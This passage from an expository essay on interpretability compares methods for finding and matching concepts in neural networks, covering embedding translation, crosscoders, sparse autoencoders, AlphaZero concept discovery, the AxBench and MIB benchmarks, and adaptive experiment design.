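if all the pairings were equally likely beforehand. An imperfect match is still worth a great deal. If 900 passages are right and 100 are wrong, and we don't know which, about 990 bits of uncertainty remain, so the match provides about 7,540.

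These bits specify which embedding in one set belongs with which in the other. An experimenter who has the passages already knows the pairing, but she learns that the shapes of the two clouds share enough detail to recover it, and that this is not plausibly a coincidence.

The bits don't describe the content of any concept. Two models' embeddings of passages about dumbbells may match perfectly whether both models associate dumbbells with muscular arms or neither does. Embeddings can be matched by their positions relative to one another, without knowing what any of them represents.

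Two models' embeddings can also be matched correctly even if some of their concepts differ. Picking one passage out of 8,192 takes only 13 bits, while an embedding has hundreds of numbers. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, 36 per cent of the squared length of a translated embedding is perpendicular to the correct one. Two models could differ in whether they represent a kettlebell as a kind of dumbbell, and every passage could still be matched, if no two passages in the test differed only in that respect. To look for such differences, a researcher could write passages that differ only in that way and study which ones the translator confuses.

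Translating embeddings between two models can help reveal what they represent if one of the models is already understood. Jha and colleagues translated embeddings of company emails into the spaces of models whose embeddings they could turn back into text. For some pairs of models, the reconstructed text revealed information about as many as 80 per cent of the emails, as scored by a language model. Similarly, a researcher with a well-tested dictionary of concepts for one network could use a translator to help look for the same concepts in another.

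### Dictionaries for two models

Sparse autoencoders offer a more direct way to compare content, because an entry that two models share usually has a description. One approach is to train a dictionary for each model, run both models on the same text, and pair entries that tend to be active on the same words. The entries' directions can't be compared, since each model has its own activation space.

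Another approach is to train one dictionary for both models. In 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team introduced a design of this kind, the crosscoder. It reads the activations a and b of two models, computes a single list f of active entries, and rebuilds both sets of activations:

â = D_A f + c_A and b̂ = D_B f + c_B

Each entry has a direction in D_A and another in D_B. If both are long, the models share the entry. If one has a length close to zero, the entry appears to belong only to the other model. This gives the researcher a list of shared concepts and a list of concepts that only one model has. Each list is far more informative than an overall score.

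The list of differences is less trustworthy than the list of shared entries, because the sparsity penalty can create false differences. Suppose a concept has strength s in a model and the penalty is λ per unit of length. Its learned length c minimises (s − c)² + λc, so c is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 3 in the first model and 0.4 in the second gets lengths of 2.5 and 0. The dictionary would list it as exclusive to the first model, although both have it. Training a probe for the concept on the second model's activations would show that the concept is there.

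Any figure for the share of common entries also needs to be compared with the figure for two dictionaries of the same model. When Paulo and Belrose trained two dictionaries on the same layer of one model, only 42 per cent of the entries matched. If dictionaries for two different models matched equally well by the same measure, the models might be as similar as the method can detect. Shared entries for single words are also weak evidence of similarity, since Heap and colleagues' results suggest that two untrained networks would share many of them.

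Gordon and colleagues' clusters are better evidence of shared concepts, since about half of them matched sparse autoencoder features from a larger model. The matched concepts are less likely to be artifacts of either method, because they appeared across methods as well as models. But both models belonged to the Pythia family, which limits what we can conclude about other learners.

### Concepts that people lack

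The comparisons so far look for what learners share. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that a network has and people don't. AlphaZero is a DeepMind chess program that learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations.

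Schut and colleagues assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. They took a position, the continuation that AlphaZero preferred, and some worse continuations that it had considered, then looked for a direction that would distinguish them:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t and j

Here z⁺ₜ is the list of activations after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the same list for a worse continuation that branches off at move j. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, keeps most entries at zero. (A solver also needs a margin or a fixed scale, because v = 0 satisfies these inequalities.) Finding v this way doesn't require naming a concept in advance. They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

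Most directions found this way may not mean anything, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They tested whether a concept was teachable by training another AI player on positions that exemplified it and checking whether the player improved on similar positions. They tested whether it was new by running AlphaZero's network on its own games and on games between grandmasters, and kept concepts that relied on activation patterns found in AlphaZero's games but not in the human ones.

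In one example, most players would capture on the h-file with a rook and continue attacking the king, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested four grandmasters in the final part of their preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. Each player tried to solve some positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves in other positions with the same concepts, and finally tried new ones. The share of positions in which they found AlphaZero's moves rose for all four players, from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42, and from 38 to 44.

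All four players improved, but the study was small. The percentages are consistent with 12 positions per round for three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, the fourth player gained only one correct answer, and the group went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. A standard test gives about a 4 per cent chance of a difference that large by luck, but even this assumes that positions with the same concept are independent. Practice or easier positions in the last round could also have contributed. A group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would provide a useful comparison.

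The players may also have learned something simpler than AlphaZero's concept, such as "consider a slow manoeuvre when an attack looks obvious". A researcher could check this by including positions where the obvious attack is correct. A player who had learned only the simple rule would get those positions wrong more often than before learning it.

Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it considers relevant to a position. Its plans often combine familiar concepts in ways that break the usual principles of chess. If they are right, the two ontologies have many of the same concepts but different relations among them.

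The study can't show how much of AlphaZero's ontology is beyond human understanding, because the teachability filter removes concepts that another player couldn't learn from examples. The novelty filter might keep an idea that grandmasters know well but rarely have a reason to use, because it relies on how AlphaZero's network represents games people played.

### Shared data and the limits of universality

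Nearly all the networks in the other comparisons learned from material that people made. Photographers choose what to photograph, cameras record the wavelengths that human eyes can see, and caption writers describe what they notice. A critic of universality argued in February 2026 that such networks are converging on the human-scale world as people record it, and that we shouldn't expect networks trained on very different data to reach the same concepts.

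The argument also draws on physics, where even temperature, the standard example of a natural abstraction, requires deciding which differences between molecular states to ignore. Theories for different scales don't always join smoothly. Wave optics approaches ray optics as the wavelength of light shrinks, but where rays bunch into bright lines, ray optics predicts infinite brightness and wave optics predicts fringes. A learner that knows only ray optics has no concept for the fringes. If reality requires a patchwork of theories, there may be no single ontology for every learner to find.

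The results for text and images are compatible with this view. Vec2vec's accuracy dropped on hospital records, as we would expect if models have similar representations mainly for common kinds of human writing. But Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on Wikipedia material, so the models' representations of hospital records might also be similar, in a way vec2vec never learned. Training it on hospital records would show which explanation is right.

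AlphaZero is harder for the critic to explain. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, and that many of these concepts became predictable around the time its knowledge of openings was developing fastest. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so human games can't be the source of the agreement. The rules of chess are the obvious alternative, since they are the same for people and AlphaZero and make some features of a position useful to any strong player. Probes can find information that a network doesn't use, but the study also used a method that didn't start from human concepts, and this too found patterns that people could interpret.

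In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another chess network. They found that human concepts such as control of the centre could be identified with up to 85 per cent accuracy in early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in deeper ones. They interpret this as a drift towards "alien representations". Other possible explanations are that the deeper layers keep the concepts in a form the test couldn't detect, or discard them after using them to choose a move.

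The evidence from chess supports a limited form of convergence, in which learners that face the same problem at the same scale develop many of the same concepts without sharing examples. It doesn't counter the argument about scale, because people and AlphaZero deal with the same 64 squares.

Researchers could separate the explanations by varying the data and the world independently. They might train one network on photographs of a city and another on radar readings from the same streets, recorded at random times so that nobody chooses what to record. As a control, they could train two networks on photographs of unrelated places. If the photograph and radar networks agreed more about the objects in the streets than the control pair did, the agreement would have to come largely from the streets.

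To test the argument about scale, researchers could train one network on the positions and velocities of simulated gas molecules and another on readings from thermometers and pressure gauges. The molecular network would learn to predict what the gas does next, but its training would not specify which differences between molecules to ignore. If it developed a concept of temperature that matched the one in the network trained on instruments, at least one abstraction would appear at both scales.

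## Which designs yield the most evidence about concepts

Training networks on radar readings or simulated gases would take a lot of work, and a researcher with a limited budget has to choose among designs that record very different things. The table compares eleven designs. The ceiling is the most information the recorded results could contain, before allowing for noise, repetition or what the researcher already knew. A dagger marks a number calculated from the size of a design. The cost entries are rough judgments.

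| Design | What a run records | Ceiling in bits | What reduces it | Question it answers | Main confound | Cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-or-fail photograph test | One pass or fail | 1† | A predictable result | Does the network reach this standard? | Other concepts that also pass | Minutes | Outputs |
| Burns and colleagues' contrast-consistent search | A label for each of n questions | n† | Dependence between questions | Does some direction obey these relations? | Other features that obey them | One small probe | Activations |
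| Du and colleagues' odd-one-out judgments | 4.7 million choices | 7.4 million† | Noise and repetition | Which things does the model judge similar? | Task and wording | Millions of queries | Outputs |
| Feather and colleagues' metamers | A picture the network treats as equivalent | 8 million per one-megabyte picture† | Sorting it into one of 16 categories, which leaves 4† | Which differences does the network ignore? | Constraints on the search | One optimization per picture | Gradients |
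| Betley and colleagues' narrow fine-tuning | 1,000 answers, scored yes or no | 1,000† | Answers that change together | What does the network link to the trained behaviour? | Training settings | One training run, then queries | Fine-tuning |
| Geiger and colleagues' alignment search | 1,000 swaps, scored match or mismatch | 1,000† | Swaps that can't change the answer | Does this variable do this job? | Too flexible a mapping | Fitting a rotation | Gradients and edits to activations |
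| Variengien's swap graph | A grouping of 200 prompts | About 900 per component† | An inactive component | Which inputs are interchangeable here? | Choice of component and prompts | 39,800 runs per component† | Edits to activations |
| Wurgaft and colleagues' curved steering | The order of seven days | 8.5† | Expecting calendar order | Does the internal shape affect the output? | Structure known in advance | Hundreds of runs | Edits to activations |
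| Leask and colleagues' feature dictionary | About 44 active entries per token | 549 per token† | Common combinations, vague labels | What might the network be representing? | Dictionary size and random seed | Training and labelling a dictionary | Activations |
| Gordon and colleagues' susceptibilities | One of 510 clusters for each of 780,000 tokens | 7 million† | Clusters of unequal size | Which tokens affect the components alike? | Poor sampling of weights | Sampling many nearby networks | Weights |
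| Jha and colleagues' translation | A pairing of 1,000 passages | 8,530† | Wrong matches | Do two networks arrange passages alike? | Shared training data | Several training runs | Embeddings |

These ceilings don't rank the designs, because the bits are about different questions. A researcher who wants to know whether a network needs the arm to recognise a dumbbell has at most one bit to learn. She could get most of it by editing photographs, and perhaps none of it from 7.4 million bits of similarity judgments. Dividing each ceiling by the number of runs or questions doesn't rank the designs either. A swap graph yields about 0.02 bits per run if she keeps only the final grouping, while an odd-one-out question can yield 1.58 bits, but odd-one-out questions can't show which inputs are interchangeable for one attention head, however many she asks.

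### The odd-one-out study in full

An odd-one-out judgment has three possible answers, so it contains at most log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, and 4.7 million judgments contain at most 7.4 million bits. This figure and the other totals in bits are calculated from the sizes that Du and colleagues reported.

Noise lowers the total. ChatGPT-3.5's answers varied so much that no embedding could have predicted more than 65.1 per cent of them. If that limit applied equally to every question, and the remaining answers were split evenly between the other two objects, each answer would provide 0.30 bits about the model's similarities, and the whole set about 1.4 million bits. The total would be higher if the model answered some questions consistently and others almost at random.

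Much of what remains is repetition. The fitted description has 66 numbers for each of 1,854 objects, or about 122,000 numbers, so the ceiling works out to 61 bits per number. The description needs far fewer, because ChatGPT's choices depended on only three to eight dimensions per object. Suppose we keep eight dimensions for each object and round each value to one of 16 levels. Specifying which eight we kept takes 32 bits, and their values take another 32. That makes about 120,000 bits for all the objects, less than 2 per cent of the ceiling. Rounding might lose some detail, but even a description ten times as long would use a sixth of the ceiling.

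A rule of thumb for the number of judgments leads to a similar conclusion. According to Studdiford and colleagues, placing n objects in d dimensions takes at least about

n × d × log₂ n

judgments of randomly chosen sets of three. For their 128 objects and 30 dimensions, that is 26,900. For 1,854 objects and 66 dimensions it is 1.3 million, so Du and colleagues collected about three and a half times the minimum. The surplus is useful because it averages out noise and allows researchers to hold some judgments back for testing. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* used 3,600 judgments of 30 words, about ten times the minimum for three dimensions, and tested the result on a tenth of them.

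None of this shows whether a network uses the dimensions for anything else. Suppose one dimension is "made of metal", and let Z be whether the network uses this property when it labels photographs. Suppose also that two networks would give identical answers to all 1.06 billion possible odd-one-out questions. One computes how metallic an object is and uses the result to label photographs. The other has learned from text how people compare objects, and doesn't use metal when it labels photographs. If these are the only two candidates, the judgments Y are the same for both, so I(Z; Y) = 0, and 4.7 million judgments leave the researcher's odds on Z unchanged.

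In practice the odds might change a little, because Schiekiera and colleagues linked models' choices to their activations, but she would need an intervention to settle the question.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Benchmarks compare methods on the same task. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests how well various methods detect a concept in text and how well they make a model write about it. It covers 500 concepts for each of four layers across two of Google's Gemma 2 models. The training examples for each concept are 72 passages expressing it, which a language model wrote, and 72 ordinary responses. The detection test also includes difficult cases, such as a word used in a different sense.

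The detection score is the probability that a passage containing the concept ranks above one that doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. Both scores are averaged over all four layers.

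| Method | Detection (0–1) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words in the passage | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder entry, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
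| Sparse autoencoder entry, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Simple methods did best in both tests. Subtracting one average from another detected concepts as well as any other method, and a written instruction steered the network best. Counting words is the most revealing baseline because it doesn't use the network's activations. A detection score of 0.91 can therefore come entirely from the text, so it is not by itself evidence that the network has the concept.

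The methods also rank differently on detection and steering. A linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than a sparse autoencoder entry chosen by its label. Using the training examples to choose entries greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. A researcher who measures only detection can easily pick a direction that steers poorly.

Sparse autoencoders scored low on detection partly because of their labels. Wu and colleagues took the test concepts from an automatically generated list of labels for the autoencoders' entries. If a label is wrong, the test passages don't match what the entry represents, and the entry fails even if it matches one of the network's real concepts. They acknowledge that the labels tend to describe particular words and miss higher-level abstractions.

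In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced those labels with tags that Stack Exchange users had given their posts, such as "baseball". They matched each entry with a tag by how often the entry was active in posts with that tag, and kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. On several forums, these entries steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting.

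AxBench sampled from the whole list of labels, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the entries that fitted a tag best, so the results aren't directly comparable. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave the selected entries their old labels back, they still steered better than randomly chosen entries, so some of the improvement came from choosing better entries rather than from better labels. The result shows that some entries in a dictionary reliably affect what the model writes about, but not that a typical entry does.

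### Swapping variables that somebody has named

Part of *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), tests methods for finding a given variable inside a language model. Each method identifies the part of the activations that is supposed to represent the variable. Interchange interventions then test whether it does, by replacing that part with its value from another input. For example, adding 17 and 25 requires carrying a one, while adding 30 and 47 doesn't. If a method has found the carry, replacing its value in the first sum with its value from the second should make the model answer 32 instead of 42.

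In another task, the variables are a city's continent, country and language. A successful swap changes one of these and leaves the others unchanged. For multiple-choice questions, the variable is the position of the right answer. The table gives the percentage of swaps in Llama 3.1 that had the predicted effect, averaged over layers. The last two rows are from a competition on the same benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

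| What the method swaps | Continent | Country | Language | Answer position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the activations at one position | 53 | 47 | 47 | 46 | 35 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder entries | 64 | 50 | 55 | 58 | 38 |
| Selected neurons | 68 | 53 | 58 | 66 | 47 |
| Coordinates found by distributed alignment search | 75 | 58 | 63 | 77 | 54 |
| The same, with a simple non-linear step | 84 | 70 | 72 | – | 53 |
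| The same, with an additional small network | 83 | 70 | 72 | 81 | – |

Neurons did better than sparse autoencoder entries on all five variables, although the same procedure selected both. Distributed alignment search did better still, as expected, since it's the only one of the original methods that learns its coordinates from the variable itself. The non-linear versions improved the results for cities by 8 to 12 points. Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear methods can find variables the model doesn't contain, as Sutter and colleagues had shown, and ask for more controls.

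No method did well on the carry, and scores for Gemma 2 were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may represent it non-linearly. If they have no such variable, a benchmark that tests for the carry gives no credit to a method that correctly identifies what they use instead. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a small network that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The network used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, where people might have used carries.

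AxBench has the same limitation, because both benchmarks start with a concept that somebody has named and score methods on whether they can find it. They test this well, but they favour methods that match the researcher's ontology over methods that might correct it.

Researchers can avoid this problem by building networks whose workings they know and hiding the answer from whoever applies the method. For a different part of the benchmark, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to use a known set of connections. Against this known answer, the best method for ranking connections by importance scored 0.81 out of 1, and a random ranking scored 0.44. The method that looked most rigorous, measuring each connection's effect exactly, scored only 0.28, possibly because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, or because it missed effects that depend on several connections at once. However,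 a network built to follow a plan may be tidier than one that found its own solution.

### Choosing each question after seeing the last answer

In all these experiments, the researcher chooses the questions in advance. In an adaptive design, she updates her beliefs after each answer and then asks the question with the highest expected information gain.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how short the bar of a dumbbell can be before a network stops classifying the object as a dumbbell. She can edit a photograph to show any whole number of centimetres from 1 to 63, and she assumes that the network accepts every length above some threshold. There are 64 possible answers, including the possibility that the network accepts none of the lengths. If they are equally likely, she needs six bits of information to find the right one.

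Testing a bar of 1 centimetre would yield only 0.12 bits, because the network will almost certainly reject it. Testing 32 centimetres yields a full bit. If the network accepts that length, the researcher tests 16 centimetres next and continues to halve the range. She needs only six photographs, whereas testing every length would take 63.

The saving depends on the assumption of a single threshold. Suppose the network accepts bars of 20 centimetres or more, but also bars of 4 centimetres or less, perhaps because two weights nearly touching resemble a different kind of dumbbell. The researcher tests 32, 16, 24, 20, 18 and 19 centimetres, concludes that the threshold is 20, and misses the exception. Ten more photographs with random lengths would give her about an even chance of finding it. Some random questions are therefore worth including even when the calculation ranks others higher.

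Adaptive design could also reduce the number of odd-one-out judgments needed, since many randomly chosen sets of three have a predictable answer. The best sets are ones on which plausible embeddings disagree, which aren't always the ones with the least predictable answers. Suppose two embeddings are equally likely, and each gives a different object a 90 per cent chance of being the odd one out, with the rest split evenly between the other two. The answer then yields 0.67 bits, on average, about which embedding is right. If three objects have nothing in common, however, every plausible embedding gives each of them a one-in-three chance, so the answer is as unpredictable as possible but yields no information about which embedding is right.

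### Predicting interventions nobody has tried

The designs would be easier to compare if they all had to predict the same thing. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. A test based on this definition would ask each method for a description of the network, and then use the description to predict the results of interventions that its author hasn't seen. The score could be

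S = (1/m) Σ log₂ [q(yᵢ) / b(yᵢ)]

where m is the number of interventions, yᵢ is what the network did after intervention i, q(yᵢ) is the probability that the description gave to that outcome, and b(yᵢ) is the probability that a simple baseline gave to it. S is the average number of bits the description saves.

For example, suppose an intervention makes a model answer "Thursday". A description that gives Thursday a probability of 0.8 saves 2.5 bits compared with a baseline that treats all seven days as equally likely. A description that gives it 0.02 loses 2.8 bits. In practice the baseline should be stronger, because predicting that the answer won't change is often right. It was right for 12 of the 16 swaps in Geiger and colleagues' tiny network.

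The description could use any concepts that lead to correct predictions, so it would get no credit just for matching human categories. The waves in the modular addition network would score well, and a carry variable that the network doesn't use would score badly. Each prompt would also count separately, so averages wouldn't hide failures. Braun notes that a steering vector that works on average can have no effect, or even the opposite effect, on particular prompts.

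An exact copy of the network would predict everything but explain nothing. One solution is to count a description's length against it, as Voita and Titov did with probes. If a description saves half a bit on each of 10,000 interventions, it saves 5,000 bits in total, so it is worthwhile only if it is shorter than that, or about 600 characters of plain text. With more interventions, a longer description could be worthwhile.

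If the organiser swaps only variables that people have named, the test has the same bias as the existing benchmarks. She should also swap randomly chosen parts of the activations, taking the replacement values from natural inputs to limit unnatural states. Mueller and colleagues' private test set already contains names and objects that the public one doesn't. The next step would be to keep the kinds of intervention private too.

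### A sequence of experiments on one concept

No single design removes every confound, but a researcher can run several in sequence, each addressing a weakness in the one before. She could study the image network's concept of a dumbbell as follows.

1. **Look for unexpected cues.** She generates pictures that raise the dumbbell score and lists the dictionary entries that are active on real photographs of dumbbells. Nobody has to think of the arm beforehand. But both lists will include cues that hardly affect the label.
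2. **Remove each cue from real photographs.** She compares each edit with the removal of a background patch of the same size. Suppose the score collapses only without the arm. The network might still be responding to something that accompanies arms, such as bare skin.
3. **Separate the arm from its companions.** She tests photographs of a sleeved arm, a robot arm and a bare leg beside a dumbbell, choosing each by its expected information gain and adding a few at random. Suppose any kind of arm will do. She now knows which inputs matter, but not whether the network represents "arm present" as a variable on the way to its answer.
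4. **Swap the variable.** She fits a rotation that exchanges "arm present" between photographs, then tests it on new ones. She repeats the procedure on a network with random weights. If the swaps work only in the trained network, the flexibility of the method can't explain the result. The variable might still be a bundle of separate parts, as "implication" was in Geiger and colleagues' BERT model.
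5. **Try to split the variable.** She searches the same coordinates for "hand" and "forearm". If neither can be swapped without the other, the layer probably treats the arm as one thing. So far, however, she has chosen every test herself.
6. **Predict a colleague's interventions.** She writes down what the arm variable does, and the colleague picks interventions she hasn't seen. If her description predicts the results better than the baseline does, it holds beyond the cases she used to develop it. It still applies to only one network.
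7. **Change the training photographs.** She trains new networks on the same photographs and others on a sporting-goods catalogue in which nobody is holding the equipment. If the arm variable contributes to the dumbbell label in every network of the first kind and none of the second, it came from the photographs.
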